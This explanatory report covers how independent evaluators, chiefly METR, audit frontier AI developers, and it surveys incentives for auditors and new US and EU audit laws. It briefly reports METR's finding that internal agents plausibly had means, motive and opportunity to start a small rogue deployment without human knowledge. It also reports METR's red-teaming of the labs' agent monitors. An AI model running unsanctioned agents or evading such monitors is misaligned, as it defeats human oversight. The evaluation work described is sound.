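Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and developers block three of the critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of seven, so the approval rate appears to be 86 percent instead of 60. METR published its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, so Anthropic evidently doesn't block every review it dislikes. But readers can't tell how many reviews went unpublished.

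### The pilot with four developers

METR got better terms earlier in the year, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from February 16 to March 16. It examined the AI agents that the companies use internally, some of which customers may never see. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

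METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means, whether they had shown any motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

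METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had considerable power over the process. Each could leave without an announcement until it approved the release of its information. The report names four companies, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

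METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with developers affected its choices. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report would therefore be of little help to a bank that wanted to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best. METR stands by its conclusions, but its dependence on the companies' goodwill is an obvious reason to ask how independent it can be.

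### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

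In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some details would help malicious people and others are commercially sensitive. It also says evaluators should know how tests of advanced models go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

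Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face may have an interest in saying so, since it could become one of the evaluators. Her point is still sound, because six people with access to millions of documents need to know which ones to open, and other experts should be able to repeat what they did.

METR's biggest study of Anthropic was already well under way when the company made its announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, so more than nine of the eleven weeks had passed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The study therefore probably understates what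 a team with employee-like access from the start could find.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The work required the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, roughly 140 working days in total. NCC Group spent 115 working days on WhatsApp's message summaries and reply suggestions alone, while METR was trying to measure how fast a whole company's research was moving.

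### What METR found in November 2026

METR published two documents about this work on November 5. One is a study of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Faster research matters for safety because a developer could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready. METR reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

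The main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published case relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

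The answer also varies with the analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

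The other document is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

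Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This was a personal view, and METR's official view is more cautious.

Inside access was most clearly useful because it let METR compare the public and private versions of the same Anthropic report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

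METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator from numbers in the private report. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but it gave readers a firm "no" where the company's own analysts had written something closer to "probably not". Neither an outside test nor a reviewer who had seen only the public version could have revealed this difference.

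### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

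That reason is plausible. A detailed account of what makes research faster would be valuable to competitors, and helping them speed up could increase the risk that METR was studying. But a developer could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and the public, unlike METR, can't tell the difference. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

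METR reports finding no clear bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check which ones it considered or why it dismissed them. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

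METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Another team of experts might therefore have read the same files and reached a different conclusion, which makes relying on METR's summary riskier than if the evidence had been clear. Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing anything more by showing the full report to a second evaluator and letting that evaluator say whether it agrees.

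The October 20 review had no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only one document. Auditors with deeper access see more confidential material, so a heavily redacted report isn't necessarily worse than an unredacted one. Readers should ask what the auditor saw, what the developer removed, and whether the auditor was free to say so. The November study does well on these questions. Its main conclusion deserves more weight than Anthropic's own statement in August, but the public still has to accept that conclusion largely on METR's word.

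### Access at other developers

OpenAI has worked with METR since at least March 2023, when METR published an evaluation of GPT-4. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers. The most recent one for OpenAI was of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Every partnership on the list involves a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement, which is easier when a developer publishes its models' weights.

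Google and Meta accepted the pilot's terms, which shows they can share internal models and raw reasoning traces with an outsider who doesn't need approval to publish. METR also names Amazon among its past partners, and xAI has given it access to models. None of this obliges a developer to do the same next year. A customer who sees METR's name in a system card should check the date, the level of access and the terms, because "independent evaluation" can describe either ten days with a model or eleven weeks in the company's offices.

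METR has also investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face. It has red-teamed (deliberately tried to defeat) the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents.

METR now proposes that developers let it regularly study three subjects. The first is their internal incidents, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The second is whether their agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third is how much AI is speeding up their research.

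A hospital couldn't use any of these studies to find out whether a developer deletes its patients' notes. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to trace a deleted chat through the company's storage, but that isn't their job. Brundage and colleagues do include the theft of user data among the risks that a frontier audit should cover, and they want auditors to verify companies' claims about it. A group of large customers could reasonably ask Anthropic to bring in an evaluator with access like METR's to check whether it deletes customers' data.

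## Judging whether the auditor can be relied on

If an auditor working inside Anthropic reported that the company deletes customers' chats on time, a hospital that accepted the report would be trusting the auditor instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement only if the auditor is likely to find any problems and willing to report them. The hospital can't repeat the audit, but it can ask how the auditor got the job, who pays for the audit, and what the auditor would lose by publishing embarrassing findings.

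### What to ask about an auditor

The first thing to check is who chose the auditor. A developer that chooses its own can approach several firms and hire the one least likely to report problems, and the audit report won't mention the others. A hospital could ask how long the auditor has had the job and whether the developer dismissed a previous auditor.

An auditor's reliability also depends on who pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though Anthropic said when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from AI companies. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests advanced models, thinks evaluators should be fairly paid and generally charges its clients a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science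 Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. These rules make it harder for a developer to buy a particular finding, but an evaluator paid a fair fee may still want the client to hire it again.

The auditor may also sell the client other services. If it earns more from consulting than from auditing, it could lose the bigger contract by writing a harsh report. Desai raises the case of a firm that helped design the controls it is now reviewing, and so has a reason to approve them. A hospital that receives a report by Accenture should ask how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

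It also matters who can end the auditor's access. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, but an evaluator that needs to see the next model to continue its work depends on the developer. Granting access for a fixed term would help, as would a duty to announce if it ends early.

Depending on the contract, a developer may be able to veto publication, redact the report, or do neither. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted version and judged the redactions on four criteria: their general scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material was important. A hospital could ask any auditor for a short statement on the same four points.

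The expertise an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors have more experience with internal controls and evidence, and that neither background is enough to assess everything. An accountant might be well suited to tracing a deleted chat through a company's storage but not to judging whether a model could help make a virus.

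Someone should check the auditor's work. Accountants who write SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, but evaluators of advanced AI have no established equivalent. A study of factory pollution in India provides the best evidence that such checks matter.

### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have a private environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

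Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions, which they followed for two years. They left a randomly chosen half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

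1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
3. They had staff from engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

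Near the end, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, so they could compare what both groups of auditors reported with independent measurements.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
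| Share of all readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of the particle readings were over the limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent were. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned than at plants that hired it. So the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

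The factories under the new system also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It seldom imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, on plants slightly over the limit, but usually did so when readings were more than ten times the limit. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

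The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money without auditing any better, and auditors who faced checks but relied on factories to hire them would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

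### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

There is no evidence of a similar rate of false reporting among evaluators of advanced AI, but nobody has run comparable repeat checks on them. The Gujarat result is a good reason to care about who hires the auditor, because certification and the threat of losing it did little on their own to prevent false reporting.

Common funding would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could use it to hire evaluators. Random assignment would be harder because probably only a handful of organisations could judge how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, whereas 42 firms audited the plants in the experiment's first year. Each evaluator would need weeks to learn how the company works, and the developer would have to share its secrets with an evaluator it hadn't chosen. For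 complicated audits like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

Repeat checks would work best for data-handling claims. A second examiner could create test chats, delete them and search the developer's storage for copies, as the first one did. Honest experts can disagree about catastrophic risk, so different conclusions there wouldn't show that either examiner had done a bad job. The second examiner could still repeat the tests behind the first one's judgement if the developer kept the same version of the model available.

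Checking 20 percent of audits would probably be too little for AI. One Gujarat audit team could cover 15 plants a year, with three visits to each. If it invented its readings on ten of those visits, the chance that checkers would repeat at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If an evaluator published two reports a year on AI developers, the chance that at least one would be checked is only 36 percent. Someone would have to check at least part of nearly every report.

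Honest reports had an effect in Gujarat partly because the regulator could punish a factory. If neither a regulator nor customers would act on an unfavorable report about an AI developer, more honest auditing might not change what the developer does.

### When an auditor's reputation fails

An auditor's opinion is worth little if nobody believes it, so auditors have a reason to protect their reputations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) that this incentive worked for a few auditors even in Gujarat. Of the 17 auditors whose accuracy they could measure, 15 reported less pollution on average than the repeat readings showed, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The more accurate auditors appeared to earn more, though the sample is too small to be sure, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best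 explanation is that cleaner factories hired honest auditors to signal to the regulator that they would comply.

*The Market for Liars* presents an economic model with a similar split among auditors. Reputable auditors refuse bribes because they would lose the higher fees that their reputation brings. Others accept bribes because even persistent refusal wouldn't earn them a good reputation. If enough auditors are honest, the extra fee for honesty eventually shrinks, and so does the incentive to refuse bribes.

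The head of Gujarat's regulator said the agency could tell good auditors from bad ones. A hospital would find this much harder, because it sees few reports by any one auditor and seldom learns which reports were wrong.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen's reputation was worth far more than those fees, but the partners who handled Enron had a strong personal interest in keeping it as a client.

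Someone who trusts reputation to keep auditors honest could reply that Andersen was destroyed for it. Clients left within months, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, much too late to save the firm. Andersen's collapse probably made some other auditors more careful.

But Andersen was punished only after Enron's bankruptcy had drawn attention to Enron's accounts. If an AI developer keeps chats it promised to delete, there may never be a similar event to expose the auditor who missed them. US lawmakers also didn't think Andersen's example was enough of a deterrent. In 2002 they created a body to oversee auditors of public companies, but they rejected a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly and left companies paying for their own audits.

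Credit-rating agencies grade bonds for investors, but the companies issuing the bonds usually pay for the grades. The agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, yet the three largest still dominate the industry. Strobl and Xia compared the grades given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The grades differed more when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

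Concern for reputation can even make a certifier less informative. In a model by Bouvard and Levy (2018), a certifier known for high accuracy attracts good sellers but can put off weaker ones, who also pay for certificates, so it may choose to be less accurate. Competition between certifiers helps if each seller can use only one, but can make the problem worse if sellers collect several certificates. AI vendors often collect several, but the model fits them only loosely because a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate cover different things.

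### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading developer to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered the title's question with a flat "No."

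Gyges's most serious objection to METR is its social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

METR has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Disclosure helps, but a reader who knows that some evaluators have friends at AI companies still can't tell whether friendship led an evaluator to soften a particular sentence. The field is also small, so a government regulator that needed the same skills might have to hire many of the same people.

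In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds similar gaps in AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. According to Bak-Coleman, the rules don't cover evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting or pending job offers, and they let donors keep undisclosed stakes in those companies. In the post's invented example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. A rule requiring evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed would address the job offer, but not his family's involvement.

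METR has a better answer on money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. However, it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges points out that these are worth a great deal of money. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, but METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, which makes them more like a gift.

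Gyges also traces an indirect link through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of. It also funded a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected this money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR names more than a dozen other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any one of them.

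Gyges is right that METR is small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's staff is large enough to study one question, such as how fast AI research is accelerating, because an auditor can interview a few people and sample the records. It is far too small to monitor the whole company, as the comparison with bank supervisors implies.

The objection about access is the hardest for METR to answer. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers.

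METR wrote that its pilot with four developers "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that it let companies leave silently partly because it needed good working relationships. It wants clearer standards for disclosure in future assessments.

METR also hasn't always claimed the role that Amodei proposed for it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Those early projects were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders and too little access for a proper evaluation. Much of Gyges's criticism therefore applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR's own claims, though Gyges also blames METR for not correcting Amodei.

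METR has said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and it has disclosed when Anthropic redacted important evidence. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have done neither. But in both of its 2026 reviews of automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. Its record does not yet show what either organisation would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

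Until then, readers should give METR's criticisms of a developer more weight than its reassurances. METR risks its access when it criticises a company, so it probably does so only when it is confident. When it reassures readers, it may have left out some unflattering claims, as it did in the pilot.

### Accreditation for AI auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on September 29, 2026, calls on AI companies to bring in independent auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Either months of rigorous testing or a brief, friendly review could meet the pledge.

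Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, and independent quality reviews. Where appropriate, an outside body would also accredit assessors by checking their competence and impartiality. Requiring accreditation would probably bring customers to Desai's own firm, and could exclude good university researchers or small non-profits that can't afford it.

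The proposals are still sensible, particularly the quality reviews. But official certification didn't stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports. Accreditation could keep out unqualified auditors, but wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to please the client. Accreditation is also easier when the work has an agreed method. Accountants have one for testing access controls, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

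The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed audit system could miss the main ways in which AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

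## Laws and contracts that back up a claim

A developer can refuse to hire an auditor, or end the auditor's access, unless a law or contract prevents it. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring outside audits of large developers' safety procedures, but the audits don't start until 2028 and cover catastrophic risks, not privacy. For promises about data, customers depend on privacy law, rules against deceiving consumers, and the contract terms they negotiated.

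### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, the Act requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent third party for an audit every year. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

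The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. These require the developer to publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do this by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A false promise to delete a hospital's notes falls well outside this definition.

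The auditor has a right to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The law doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

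Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Even if they request the report, it only has to give them a redacted version, so an attorney general deciding whether to sue might start with a report that is missing important passages. The developer must keep the full text and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what it removed and why.

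A court can fine the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and it would hardly affect a decision worth $50 million. The published report may deter developers more because it puts their reputations at risk.

The most useful provision is probably the one that lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This law would not have stopped Anthropic from replacing its threshold for biological weapons.

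The law might also not have covered the failure of Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but an incident qualifies only if it involves actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, so it would presumably have had nothing to report. An auditor could have raised the failure if Anthropic's framework had promised filters on every route.

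### Disclosure laws and rules for auditors

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, also makes large developers publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. Advocates tried and failed to get audits into the two earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce each law, so a hospital that relied on a false safety statement couldn't sue under any of them.

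California added two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary, and under the law no developer has to hire one of these organizations. A developer may still want to, because if someone sues over harm from its AI, the court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That could also tempt a developer to look for a lenient auditor.

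AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, which would do little to discourage an auditor who hopes to work there the following year.

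Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, in addition to doing their own testing.

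The code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed an assessment, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. A company that finds no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company might also find none because it offered unattractive terms.

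OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

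### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

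The accord creates no legal duties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), President Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Desai identified gaps in who may assess a company and what independence means. Another gap is that the reports go to the company's own board, not to its customers. The accord may be useful mainly as a public statement. If a signatory never hired an outside evaluator, an attorney general could argue that it had misled its customers, though the accord's vague wording would make that hard to prove.

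Two proposals in Congress would go further, but neither had become law by early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would have licensed auditors assess whether a developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. That would address the problem of a company fully complying with a weak framework. But under the draft, risk mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it is hard to see how an auditor could calculate that.

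The draft also counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, which seems to cover Anthropic's missing filters. Its section on the "federalization" of state laws about AI model development could replace some or all of the Illinois law before the first audits begin.

The other proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves under government supervision. That authority can fine brokers and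 expel them from the business, and an AI body without similar powers would do little more than evaluate models.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What someone checks | Who sees the result | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law's framework rules | The public and the state, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
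| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | No required audit; developers report on themselves | The public, and the state for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No required audit; developers report on themselves | The public, and the state for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
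| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors who seek its approval | Auditors' expertise and independence | The agency and the legislature | Loss of approval | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Registration and independence | The agency, with a public register | Removal and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Nothing yet | Legislators | None | Possible bill in 2027 |
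| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Severe risks from the most capable models | The Commission, with a public summary where needed | Fines under the AI Act | Fines since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whether safety controls work | A committee of the company's board | None | Signed September 2026 |

### Whether audits should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory audits is that they stop careless developers from undercutting careful ones. A legal duty also makes auditors' access more secure. A developer in Illinois could dismiss an auditor it found troublesome, but it would have to hire another that year.

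Supporters often compare AI audits with financial audits. "Businesses would not work without audited financial statements," the head of the Transparency Coalition told California legislators, according to Citizen Portal. The comparison is fair but limited, because AI auditors still lack the agreed methods that accountants have.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised roughly this objection when it called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature". It said that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". Illinois has the same difficulty, because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards that barely exist for frontier AI. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, so they may come too late for the first audits. MultiState is more hopeful and notes that the delay until 2028 gives people about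 a year and a half to develop the expertise. Waiting for perfect standards would be a mistake, because auditors probably won't develop good methods unless they have audits to do.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large. *AB 1405*, by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that audits are expensive. METR's study of Anthropic took about 140 working days. Even at an assumed, generous rate of $2,000 a day, that work would cost $280,000, or less than 0.06 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. A start-up could struggle to afford the same amount, which is a good reason for the threshold.

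Two other objections are harder to answer. The industry could gain too much influence over the audits, since California's working groups on audit standards must include engineers from AI companies. The groups need their knowledge, but these engineers will help write standards that their employers may be audited against. Adding auditors also increases the number of people who could leak model weights or details of a weapons safeguard. Having auditors read sensitive material on site reduces that risk, but if they can't take notes, they will struggle to document their findings well enough for anyone to check them later.

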